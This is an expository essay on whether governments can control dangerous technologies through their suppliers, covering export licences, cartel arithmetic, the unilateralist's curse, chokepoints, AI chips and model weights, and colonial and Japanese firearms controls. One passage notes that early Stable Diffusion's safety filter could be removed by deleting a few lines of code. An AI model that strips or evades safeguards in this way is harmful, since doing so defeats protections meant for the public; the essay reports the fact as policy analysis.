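# Can a central authority keep control of a dangerous technology once several suppliers compete?

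## What it means to control a technology through its suppliers

Supply-side control is the attempt to control a dangerous technology by regulating its suppliers. Suppliers are usually fewer than users and easier to find, so a government that can direct them can largely decide who gets the technology without dealing with buyers directly. States have tried this with firearms, nuclear equipment, encryption software and armed drones, and the United States is now trying it with the chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). All these attempts have the same weakness, which is that a buyer refused by one supplier may find another. It remains unclear how much control a government keeps as more suppliers enter the market.

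Most of the technologies at issue are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), a University of Maryland study, gives the example of imaging satellites, which have many commercial customers, help to verify arms-control treaties and also make weapons more accurate. Some security experts apply the term to anything with a conceivable future military use, while many scientists and entrepreneurs who work on civilian products dismiss worries about military use as hypothetical.

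Because a dual-use technology also has legitimate uses, a government rarely wants to stop all sales. It wants to allow some buyers and uses and block others, and it will mistakenly block some legitimate ones and allow some harmful ones. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse.

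### Authority, suppliers and buyers

Controlling a technology through its suppliers involves an authority, suppliers and buyers. The authority is the government, or group of governments acting together, that tries to decide who may obtain the technology and on what terms. A supplier is a state or firm able and willing to provide it. A company that could build missiles but never sells them is not a supplier, because a buyer refused elsewhere cannot get one from it. Buyers may be states, companies, armed groups or individuals.

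A government whose state-owned company exports reactors is both authority and supplier, so it has an interest in the sales it has to judge. A government can order a firm on its own territory to turn a customer away, and can prosecute it for disobeying, but if the supplier is another state, the government has to persuade, pay or threaten it. Buyers who are refused can go to another supplier, get the item through a permitted buyer who passes it on (called diversion in export control), or learn to make it, in which case they may later become suppliers themselves.

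The market around these parties takes one of three forms. It may have a single supplier, several suppliers that compete for the same customers, or several that follow common rules on what they sell, to whom and under what conditions. The last form is a suppliers' cartel, and seven nuclear exporters formed one in 1974. The number of suppliers alone does not determine the form, because ten exporters that follow a common rule can leave a buyer with fewer options than two that do not. The form can also change, as when a cartel starts to turn into a competitive market because a member defects by breaking the common rule to win a sale.

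One product can also involve two of these markets, as when dozens of firms assemble it but all depend on a single maker of an essential part. Production of that part is a chokepoint, and Gallagher and colleagues think it may be feasible to control hardware through scarce materials and components.

### What the authority is trying to achieve

"Control" covers at least four aims. An authority may want to deny someone the technology altogether, or it may settle for delaying them. It may allow the sale but attach conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to admit inspectors. Or it may mainly want to know who has the technology, how much they have and where it is.

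Denial is the most ambitious of these and has a poor record. Looking at American policy since the Cold War, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that refusals aimed at weapons of mass destruction "slowed but rarely stopped" determined buyers, so the policy usually achieved delay rather than denial. That record probably understates the effect of refusals, because a government that gave up after an early refusal leaves little trace in such a history. They also find that refusals spurred some of their targets to develop the technology at home, so a delay can end with one more supplier in the market. The value of the delay depends on its length and on what the authority does with the time. Building a defence or negotiating a treaty, for example, may be possible in five years but not in five months.

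Conditions need the buyer's consent, and the authority's hold on the buyer tends to last only while the buyer still wants something, such as fuel, spare parts or the next model. Gallagher and colleagues describe a broader version called cooperative management, in which suppliers and buyers alike accept rules on legitimate use and enough openness for others to check on them. They acknowledge that it is hard to agree on the rules, harder to be confident that everyone obeys them, and especially difficult to respond to a violator. Even so, they judge that such arrangements for nuclear technology proved more stable and successful than refusals to supply did for conventional military technology. The two technologies differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the method caused the better results.

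Knowing who holds what is useful even to an authority that never refuses a sale. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call this capacity visibility and distinguish it from the ability to steer resources towards some projects and the ability to enforce rules. They argue that visibility lets governments anticipate problems and negotiate and carry out agreements with one another. Refusing a sale can reduce visibility, because a buyer who then turns to a smuggler does not leave the name and address that a licensed sale would have put on record.

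It also matters whom the authority is acting against. A government may strengthen its allies and deny the technology to its rivals, or it may join with its rivals to keep the technology from everyone else, including its own allies. Gallagher and colleagues call these approaches "allies versus adversaries" and "suppliers against seekers", and warn against pursuing both at once. A government that has just refused to sell a rival its best machine tools is poorly placed to ask that rival to join an embargo.

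A regime can therefore fail at denial and still do well on delay, conditions or knowledge. Each of the nine cases below, from colonial firearms to the AI agreements of 2026, needs a separate judgment on each of the four aims.

### Materials, machines, information and services

How firmly an authority can control a technology depends a great deal on what kind of thing it is. Materials, such as enriched uranium or the chemicals used to make a nerve agent, are comparatively easy to control. Inspectors can weigh them, and manufacture uses them up, so a buyer with a continuing programme has to keep buying. But many of them also have ordinary industrial customers, and a large legal trade can hide a small illegal one. Even so, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, much of the export control regime connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, restricts the chemicals and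 their precursors rather than information about their toxicity or manufacture.

A machine, whether a rifle, a centrifuge or a computer chip, is also a physical object that a supplier can refuse to hand over. Making one may require expensive facilities and tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot get from a manual. Gallagher and colleagues note that the harder these are to obtain, the fewer suppliers there will be, even without controls. Once sold, however, the machine may work for years whether or not the supplier approves of how the buyer uses it, and the buyer can resell it. If the machine needs spare parts or maintenance, the supplier regains some control.

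Information is much harder to contain. Anyone who has a blueprint, a computer program or a trained AI model can pass on any number of copies and keep the original, so every recipient is a potential new supplier. Sastry and colleagues use the term "copy problem" for what happens after publication. Once someone has downloaded a file, further copies cost almost nothing, and deleting the original from its website does not remove the copies people already have.

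Secrecy can protect information before it is published. Afterwards the authority has to rely on the law (intellectual property, contracts, criminal penalties), which Sastry and colleagues consider far from reliable, especially across borders. They worry, among other things, that such rules hamper law-abiding people at home without restraining foreigners or criminals. Gallagher and colleagues expect attempts to deny access to a technology that is almost entirely software to fail. They raise the possibility of writing the code so that it will not run in certain circumstances, but call the idea speculative. Information alone may do little, however. Someone with the design of a new toxin still has to make and release it, so an authority that cannot control the design may be able to control the ingredients.

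A service leaves both the machine and the information with the provider. The customer of a cloud company, for instance, sends instructions over a network to computers that the company possesses. The company can cut the connection after the sale, whereas a seller of rifles has no such control. Providers can also check who their customers are, block certain requests and close the accounts of people who break the terms, all measures that Anderljung and Hazell discuss for AI models. But a customer can lie about his identity, and he keeps whatever he has already got from the service. Filters also catch harmless requests. When Anderljung and Hazell were writing, DALL-E 2, an image generator from the American company OpenAI, blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. And the provider has little control over a customer who can obtain his own copy of what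 he rents.

### Export licences and foreign availability

Governments usually control a technology's suppliers through export licences, which give permission to send a particular item abroad. The government publishes a list of the goods, software and technical knowledge that need a licence. An exporter applies, stating what it wants to send, how much and to whom, and officials approve the application, refuse it or approve it with conditions.

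A refusal achieves little if the customer can buy the same thing from the country next door. The name for that situation is foreign availability: a buyer whom one country refuses can get a comparable product from another. American regulations turn the idea into a test for items under national-security controls. It appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the work of the Commerce Department office that handles these licences, and it has four parts:

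- The alternative comes from a source outside the United States.
- It is of comparable quality, which includes function, performance and service life.
- The buyer's country can get it in fact, by making it at home or by obtaining it from a third country.
- There is enough of it to make the American refusal ineffective. For countries on a list that includes Russia and China, that means enough to meet their military needs.

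An exporter whose application has failed has 90 days to claim foreign availability, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within four months of the start of the assessment. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary approves the licence for the items, countries and quantities in the application, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse. A separate assessment can lead to the removal of the control altogether. The President can override either result on national-security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments of the countries supplying the alternative to try to eliminate it. In effect, the United States either lets its own firms compete with the second supplier or keeps the control in place while it tries to negotiate that supplier's exit from the market.

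The Bureau of Industry and Security ordinarily does not count the alternative as available to a country outside the list if that country could get it only with a licence from a government that cooperates with the United States on export controls. This provision bears directly on suppliers' cartels, because it means a second source matters for this test when its government does not keep the common rules.

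### Chips, compute, weights and models

An AI chip is a processor suited to the vast number of calculations that AI models require. Its most familiar relative is the graphics card in a gaming computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the graphics processing unit as a chip that was first used for computer graphics and now does much of the computation for training and running AI. Sastry and colleagues use the term "AI chip" only for high-end chips that go into data centres.

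Compute is the processing power needed to train a model and to run it afterwards. A person who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter uses a little compute in a distant data center. Training and serving an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, according to Sastry and colleagues (2024). Companies also rent out compute, which complicates the American controls on AI chips because a customer can use the hardware as a service without owning it.

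Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, defines them as setting how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. A phone that translates a menu without an internet connection is using a file of weights stored in its own memory. Because weights are information, they can be copied like any other file. Training them may take a large data centre, but a single copy of the finished model runs on much less hardware, and Sastry and colleagues observe that this makes it very hard to detect where copies are running.

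A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's or a partner's service. A chatbot app, for example, sends the user's question to the provider's computers and receives the answer, while the weights stay on those computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A small one can run on a laptop without an internet connection. Bengio and colleagues list Claude 4, from the American company Anthropic, among the closed models, and Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek among the open-weight ones. They add that "open-weight" is not the same as "open source", since many developers who publish weights do not release their training code and data.

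Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall the copies already on other people's computers or make their owners install a correction. Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code, according to Anderljung and Hazell. So *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model's worst-case risk by what it could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. It also lists the spread of power and easier safety research among the benefits of open weights, and warns that keeping some models closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

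Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could run the model without the developer's permission on a machine the developer cannot switch off, much like someone who had downloaded an open-weight model.

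## Why each added supplier makes control harder, and what can offset it

A supplier that follows a common rule gives up sales now in return for benefits later. Economists have studied this trade-off mostly in price-fixing cartels, where they can say fairly precisely how each new member changes the odds that members will keep to the agreement.

### The arithmetic of a cartel

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, start from firms that make an identical product at identical cost. Suppose that at the agreed price the whole group earns a profit of 100 a period, so that each of n suppliers gets 100/n. Suppliers care less about later profits than about present ones, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much less. If δ is 0.9, a payment of 100 in the next period is worth 90 now. Keeping the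 rules indefinitely is therefore worth

(100/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (100/n) / (1 − δ).

A supplier that slightly undercuts the others takes all their customers and earns the full 100, but only once. The others answer with a price war, which drives the price down to cost and ends everyone's profit. So cheating is worth 100, and restraint pays only if

(100/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

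The threshold is 0.5 for two suppliers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. With each added supplier, a member has a smaller share to lose in a price war and a larger share to take from the others.

These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. If a period is a year and suppliers discount the future only for interest, at 5%, δ is about 0.95, and up to 21 suppliers could keep to the agreement. But this assumes that the others notice a breach at once. If they need L periods, the cheat collects 100 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive the same effect for profits of any size. At 5% interest, if cheating can go unnoticed for four years, the largest workable cartel shrinks from 21 members to five.

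Penalties, by contrast, lower the threshold. If someone can fine a cheating supplier 50 at the moment of the breach, cheating brings in only 50, and the threshold for five suppliers falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If the fine arrives one period later, the threshold is about 0.69.

| Suppliers | Share of each | δ needed if others notice at once | δ needed if they notice after four periods | δ needed with an immediate penalty of 50 |
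|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 33 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

With the penalty, ten suppliers need no more patience than five need without it.

A supplier also gives less weight to future profits when it doubts that it will still be in the market. Ivaldi and colleagues consider the risk that an outsider may arrive with an innovation and drive out the existing firms. If that risk is 20% a year and the interest rate is 5%, their formula, extended to n suppliers, implies that a cartel can last with at most four members. A member with much lower costs than the rest is also hard to hold to the agreement, because it can still make money in a price war by selling just below its rivals' costs.

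Even a group that meets the condition may not cooperate. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that sufficiently patient firms can end up with anything from full collusion to none, and that they usually need a way to tell one another what they intend.

### Catching a secret breach

The delay L depends on how suppliers learn of one another's deals. Stigler (1964) built his account of cartels in *A Theory of Oligopoly* on this problem. He assumed that a member who can cheat in secret earns more than one who conforms, so every cartel has to police itself. This mostly means detecting price cuts, because rivals who know of a cut will match it and the cheater will lose the advantage.

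Secret price cuts are hard to detect because a supplier rarely sees its rivals' invoices. It sees its own customers leaving, but customers also leave for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the supplier to a dice player who expects to lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 might be bad luck, but losing 400 in 1,000 is much harder to explain that way. A supplier may therefore have strong evidence of cheating only after a rival has benefited from it for a long time.

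More rivals mean more room for this kind of cheating, because the cheat can take a few customers from each. In one of Stigler's examples, ten firms serve 100 buyers, and a buyer returns to its usual seller nine times in ten. One firm can raise its sales by about 5% at the expense of any single rival before that rival becomes suspicious, or by about 50% at the expense of all nine. If the nine pool what they know, the firm can gain only about 29% before they become suspicious. A group can therefore offset part of the effect of its size by making its members report their sales to each other.

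Rivals can also discover secret deals. If each price cut has a 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that rivals discover at least one of 100 cuts is 63%. Stigler concluded that sellers would keep to the agreed price with small customers and cheat with large ones. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the United States government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among manufacturers, since a large, infrequent order increases the gain from undercutting and delays the punishment. Orders for nuclear power stations are also large and infrequent, which makes export control harder.

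A seller can break the agreement while still charging the agreed price, by quietly dropping a demand for inspections, which leaves less trace than a discount. Stigler expected agreements to work best when buyers truthfully disclose what each seller has offered, as a government does when it opens sealed bids in public. But an importer who wants laxer terms has a strong reason not to disclose offers truthfully.

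Stigler's own data suggest some caution about looking only at the number of suppliers. In 53 American cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates, after allowing for circulation, were about 5% above average where there was one evening newspaper and about 5% below where there were two. Among radio stations in four states, rates were only about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Stigler thought that the number of buyers, their turnover and the relative size of the sellers mattered as much as the number of rivals. The newspaper and radio markets were ordinary commercial ones, in which no seller was trying to keep a product from a customer.

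### Why refusing to sell is harder than fixing a price

Unlike a price cartel, which makes its members richer, a cartel of denial usually costs its members money, because they agree to withhold a product that somebody wants to buy. The 100/n in the calculation above was income from sales. A supplier that turns a customer away gets none of that income, though it may gain safety.

Cheating is also harder to punish in a denial cartel than in a price cartel. Members of a price cartel can hurt a cheat by starting a price war. If one member of a denial cartel sells a missile, the others can hardly retaliate by selling more missiles, since that would spread the weapons they are trying to contain. Ivaldi and colleagues state as a general condition that retaliation must be in the interest of those who carry it out, and in a denial cartel it often would not be.

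Unlike profit, safety does not have to be divided among suppliers. Suppose that keeping a technology from a certain buyer is worth 20 a period to each supplier, while selling brings 100 once. If everyone else also refuses, refusing is worthwhile when 20/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.8, whether there are two suppliers or ten. The number of suppliers matters when others might sell. If each of nine others has a 5% chance of selling, a refusal keeps the technology from the buyer only 63% of the time, and the threshold rises to about 0.87. If someone else is certain to sell, a supplier that refuses gives up 100 and protects nobody, which is why exporters often argue that the buyer will get the product anyway.

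A group of this kind therefore needs something that a price cartel can do without. Its members may all fear the same buyer enough to accept the loss, but suppliers seldom share that fear equally, and a distant supplier who values the denial at 2 a period instead of 20 needs a δ of 0.98 to refuse. Alternatively, someone may compensate the members with money or access to other business, or an outside enforcer may impose the penalty that they will not or cannot impose on each other.

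The choice of rule also matters, because competing suppliers should find it easier to agree on conditions for sales than on outright denial. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), describes a type of nuclear cartel that restricts enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce bomb material, but lets its members keep selling reactors under inspection. A common inspection rule works much like a fixed price, since the sale goes ahead but the buyer cannot get easier terms from another supplier.

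### Buyers who play suppliers off against each other

Without such a rule, the buyer can do much to break suppliers' restraint. Gheorghe starts from the buyer's limited budget, which means that when one nuclear exporter makes a sale, several others lose one. Each exporter fears that a rival will offer a better deal, and the buyer can exploit this by inviting them to outbid one another. The buyer may not even need to do so, because any exporter with competitors knows that the customer could go elsewhere, even when the two negotiate one-on-one. Only a sole supplier is free of that pressure.

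Suppliers compete on price, quality and terms of use, and in Gheorghe's account all three can help a buyer who secretly wants a bomb. A cheaper reactor leaves more money for the military programme. A larger one produces more spent fuel, from which the buyer can extract plutonium. Looser terms help the buyer most directly, and a supplier known for strict inspections risks losing the contract to a more lenient one. Stigler noticed that buyers often invent offers to test sellers, so a supplier may relax its conditions to match terms that no rival has offered.

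Gheorghe illustrates how fast a buyer's opportunities multiply by calculating that someone with access to ten suppliers, who has four of them compete at a time, has 210 possible bids. The formula actually counts groups, since there are 210 ways to choose four suppliers out of ten and only five ways to choose four out of five. This 42-fold increase doesn't measure how much stronger the buyer becomes, because the groups overlap heavily, the ten suppliers can still make only ten separate offers, and the buyer needs just one that suits him. If all ten insist on the same inspections, he will face that demand in every group. The number does illustrate how little a buyer depends on any particular supplier taking part in the auction.

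### Suppliers who misjudge the danger

So far the suppliers have broken ranks for money, but they may also do so with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for the world, and each separately estimates whether the step would do good, with some random error. If the step is harmful, it will still happen if just one person's error is optimistic enough, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

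If each of n suppliers independently releases a technology with probability p, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each supplier independently has a 5% chance, p, of releasing the technology, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one supplier, 14% with three and 40% with ten. If one of the ten releases something others can copy, such as the weights of an AI model, the restraint of the other nine achieves very little. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of the harm relative to the typical error in each actor's estimate of the release's value. If the net harm equals one standard deviation of that error, the chance of a mistaken release is about 16% with one actor and about 50% with four.

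The calculation depends heavily on the suppliers deciding independently. If they always reached the same judgement, the chance that at least one releases would stay at 5%, however many there were. Partial agreement is more plausible, since suppliers read much of the same evidence. Suppose the evidence looks alarming in nine situations out of ten, and each supplier then has a 2% chance of releasing. In the tenth, it looks reassuring, and each has a 32% chance. Each supplier's average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten releases is 26% instead of 40%.

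Suppliers also react to one another. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, led to a discussion of the fact that the naive actors in this model learn nothing from what others do. A supplier who notices that nobody else has released the technology might reasonably wonder why. Bostrom and colleagues themselves calculate that rational actors would become more cautious as their number grew, even without talking to each other. In their example, where the errors in actors' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, each actor should require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54 if there are two actors and at least 1 if there are four.

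Reactions to rivals can also make matters worse. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and, according to Bostrom et al., set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. If the fear of being overtaken raised each supplier's probability from 5% to 8%, the figure for ten suppliers would be 57%.

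Suppliers also differ in how much risk they add. If nine careful suppliers each have a 1% chance of releasing the technology and one reckless supplier has a 30% chance, the chance of a release is 36%, most of it from the reckless supplier. An authority in that position would do better to focus on that supplier than on the total.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in such a situation becomes less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, notes that they concede history does not clearly support it. The same arithmetic also counts against giving every member a veto. If each of ten suppliers has a 5% chance of mistakenly objecting to a harmless sale, requiring unanimity will block 40% of harmless sales.

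### How refusals attract new suppliers

The number of suppliers depends partly on the controls, because refused buyers are unserved customers who may be willing to pay more than before. Suppose it costs 300 to set up production and refused buyers would bring a newcomer 50 a period. At a δ of 0.9, that income is worth 500, so entry is profitable. If the existing suppliers refused fewer buyers and left only 20 a period, the income would be worth 200 and the newcomer would stay out. Patience helps the members of a cartel to hold back, but it also makes the market they have abandoned more attractive to an outsider with equally long plans. At a δ of 0.8, the same 50 a period would be worth only 250, too little to cover the setup cost.

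Existing suppliers show less restraint when a newcomer might enter, because they gain less from protecting a market they may lose. For two suppliers, Ivaldi and colleagues put the threshold at 1/(2 − μ), where μ is the chance that a newcomer drives profits to zero in a given period. The threshold is 0.5 when μ is zero and rises to 0.67 when μ is 0.5. A newcomer also need not join the existing suppliers in their restraint. Gheorghe observes that a supplier outside the nuclear cartel is freer to offer terms that buyers like, so it profits from the rules its competitors obey.

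How quickly this happens depends on the barriers to entry, which are far lower for a published program than for a factory. A buyer who was refused may even become the new supplier.

An authority can try to prevent this by selling the technology itself. Gheorghe describes great powers that export nuclear technology when they cannot organise a cartel, partly to influence what is sold and partly to learn what the buyer intends. A customer with a reliable supply has less reason to pay for its own factory, but the authority risks spreading the technology it wants to contain.

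### Chokepoints

If ten sellers all rely on one maker of an essential part, a government with power over that maker can set rules for all ten without their agreement. In the cartel condition, n is then the number of firms that make the part. When n is 1, the threshold is zero because there is no other member to betray.

A chokepoint also provides a way to punish violators, which an agreement among suppliers to withhold the technology tends to lack. A seller who breaks the rules can lose access to the part, and with it the income from all his other customers, which may be many times what he earned from the forbidden sale.

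The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the use of such positions "weaponized interdependence". Their 2019 article of that name deals with networks, such as those in finance and communications, in which most traffic runs through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off.

But using a chokepoint can weaken it. A seller who has lost access to a part, or fears he may, has the same reason as any refused buyer to find or finance a second source. If one appears, the threshold jumps from zero to 0.5, and the two part-makers face the usual problem of a cartel. A state that cuts sellers off freely may therefore lose its chokepoint sooner, though it gets little denial from the chokepoint if it never uses it.

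### The case against a single supplier

Having only one supplier might make control easier, but a monopoly is dangerous in other ways, starting with the power it gives to whoever holds it. Buyers who cannot go elsewhere have to accept inspections, but they also have to accept high prices or political demands unrelated to safety. Secrecy makes such abuse harder to challenge. In the late 1970s the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together and published how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite without proper public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues treat the publication as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse, but someone who thinks the elite was making poor decisions may see it as a correction.

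A single supplier is also a single point of failure. If war, bankruptcy or an accident stops it, legitimate users lose the technology too. There is also no backup for control if the supplier's policy or government changes. Even a monopolist with a stable policy has many chances to make a mistake. If it makes one decision a year, each with an independent 5% chance of a harmful release, the chance of at least one such release in ten years is about 40%, the same as for ten suppliers that each decide once.

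A monopoly may also weaken defence, because outsiders cannot easily study a threat they have no access to, and the monopolist may have neither the staff nor the motive to do all of that work. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne version of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help someone build a weapon, but it could also help people trying to develop protection against it. The argument for wider access is much weaker where defences take years to build and an attacker could use the same information within weeks.

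A lone supplier may also be careless. Choi's 2012 dissertation at Seoul National University, *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, compared three export relationships of the 1960s and 1970s. Canada and the United States competed hard for India, a large and politically important customer, and compromised on safeguards although they recognised the risk. The Soviet Union was North Korea's only supplier. It saw little commercial value there, trusted in its political influence, and paid little attention to what its exports might make possible. South Korea, where competition was moderate, faced the strictest conditions. The United States persuaded Canada to agree on stringent terms and kept France from supplying reprocessing technology.

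Choi concludes that moderate competition is healthier than either extreme, because suppliers then watch one another without being desperate for the sale. This general claim rests on only three cases, India, North Korea and South Korea, which differed in much more than the number of their suppliers. In South Korea, the United States was also policing the other two exporters, so the strict terms may owe more to American pressure than to moderate competition.

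## Firearms: colonial North America, Tokugawa Japan and the Brussels Act of 1890

Governments have tried to restrict firearms when suppliers competed, when there was nearly a single supplier, and when suppliers formed a cartel. In colonial North America, several European powers sold guns to the same customers. In Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to the 1860s, one government supervised both the gunsmiths and foreign trade. In 1890, the main exporting states signed a treaty to keep modern rifles out of most of Africa.

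### Colonial bans in North America

Some colonies threatened to execute people who armed their Indigenous neighbours. One of the first laws at Jamestown, the English settlement in Virginia, made it treason, punishable by hanging, to sell or give them guns, powder or shot. The West India Company, which ran the Dutch colony of New Netherland on the Hudson River, passed an ordinance that made arms sales punishable by death, according to Literary Hub's *Indigenous Agency*. The French policy was to sell guns only to Indigenous people who had accepted baptism, and some customers converted, at least nominally.

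The Dutch ban conflicted with the colony's main business. Traders at Fort Orange, on the site of today's Albany, could not get enough beaver pelts from the Mohawks without offering guns and ammunition. The Mohawks belonged to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a league of five nations in what is now upstate New York. In *Thundersticks*, a history of firearms in Native America, Silverman (2016) argues that Indigenous nations wanted guns partly to resist colonists but mostly to fight one another.

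The Dutch could easily meet that demand. Silverman cites an estimate that the Netherlands was making 14,000 muskets a year around the time it founded the colony, most of them for export. By the 1640s, most gun parts at Mohawk archaeological sites came from high-quality weapons that were up to date even in Europe. By the 1660s, Dutch gunsmiths seem to have been making a model specifically for Indigenous buyers. It weighed about 7.5 pounds, while many European guns weighed as much as 16, so it suited long journeys and ambushes. Gunsmiths are unlikely to have designed a model for these customers if a ban had kept them from buying guns.

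Friedemann's *A book review of “Thundersticks”* reproduces much of the book's explanation of why such bans failed. No colonial or imperial government ever controlled enough of the continent, or even of one region, to cut Indigenous nations off completely. Each colony had weak authority over its own traders and none over those of neighboring colonies, and some government and military officers joined the illegal trade. Buyers kept up ties with more than one dealer, and these dealers might come from rival empires, different English colonies, or Indigenous nations that carried guns inland as middlemen. Because every colony, and often every trader, could break a ban on its own, counting empires understates the number of suppliers.

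A government that refused to sell guns was the only one to suffer for it. In the Juneau Empire's *New book explores how firearms changed Native America*, Silverman says Indigenous fur sellers shut out the Russians for refusing to trade guns. Spain had more success in the Southwest, where its policies and the poverty of colonial New Mexico and Texas kept guns scarce until the mid-nineteenth century or later. But the Comanches of the southern Plains still got guns from their eastern neighbours, the Wichitas, who had obtained them from French, British and American sources along the Mississippi.

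Indigenous nations also tried to control the supply. The Mohawks waylaid Oneida and Onondaga traders on their way to the Dutch, although all three nations belonged to the same league. Elsewhere, buyers threatened to take their furs to another dealer if their current one armed their rivals. A nation that controlled the local gun market for a while could raid its neighbours and trade the captives for more guns. In the Southeast, such raiders and their colonial customers enslaved as many as 50,000 people between 1660 and 1720.

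Silverman (2018), in *Shot through with Contradictions*, observes that these raids subsided only when the victims had guns too. He also thinks the spread of guns created a world of endemic violence in which men were likely to die young. A complete ban might have prevented some of this, but a ban that reached only some nations would have left those nations vulnerable to the others.

### Powder and repairs

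The seller of a musket kept some power over the buyer, because the weapon was useless without powder and eventually needed a gunsmith. Indigenous nations never made their own guns or gunpowder. Within a generation or two, some told colonists that their young people had lost the habit of hunting with bows and would starve without ammunition and repairs.

Colonial governments made some use of this dependence. According to the passages in Friedemann, their wartime embargoes reduced the flow of arms but rarely stopped it, and the shortages put pressure on enemy nations to end their campaigns. In peacetime, officials gave powder, shot and free repairs as diplomatic gifts, and used them to recruit warriors or to steer a nation towards peace or war with another. But no colonial government managed to use the need for munitions to make a nation cede land or surrender people to colonial courts. A nation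 with a second supplier could refuse such terms. The embargoes thus seldom kept arms from enemies, though they had somewhat more success in winning modest concessions.

The United States disarmed the nations of the Great Plains in the late nineteenth century, after the rival empires had gone. The empires' departure may not explain the disarmament, because Silverman finds that the Lakotas and Blackfeet remained formidably armed until their subjugation. Disarmament therefore seems to have followed defeat instead of causing it. He attributes the defeats mainly to hunger, war-weariness, disease and the far greater numbers of the settlers, who also had Indigenous allies.

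### What the Tokugawa government controlled

Japanese craftsmen began making guns almost as soon as the first ones arrived. In 1543, Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm showed their matchlock muskets to the lord of the island of Tanegashima, who bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), gives this account and adds that guns played an important part in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa to power.

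The best-known account of what happened next is *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Kirkus Reviews summarised it as saying that guns had prevailed over swords by 1575 and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of European ones, but that after 1637 the Japanese abandoned guns for more than 200 years. Perrin took this as evidence that a society can give up a weapon it already has, and he offered Japan as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Both supporters and opponents of gun control have since repeated his story.

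Historians of Japan largely reject Perrin's claim that the country gave up the gun. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence that guns remained common, above all in villages. Peasants in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 2,173 firearms in 1641, four years after the supposed turning point, up from 1,630 in 1634. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting in 1745 and 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain, peasants had over 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had only 200.

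In 1588 Hideyoshi Toyotomi, who ruled Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered peasants to hand over swords, bows, spears and firearms. Enomoto explains that in practice Hideyoshi's officials cared mostly about who carried swords, since a pair of swords marked a man as a warrior. Later authorities could be just as relaxed about guns. After a great uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his territory, but the successor appointed by the central government gave them back in 1639.

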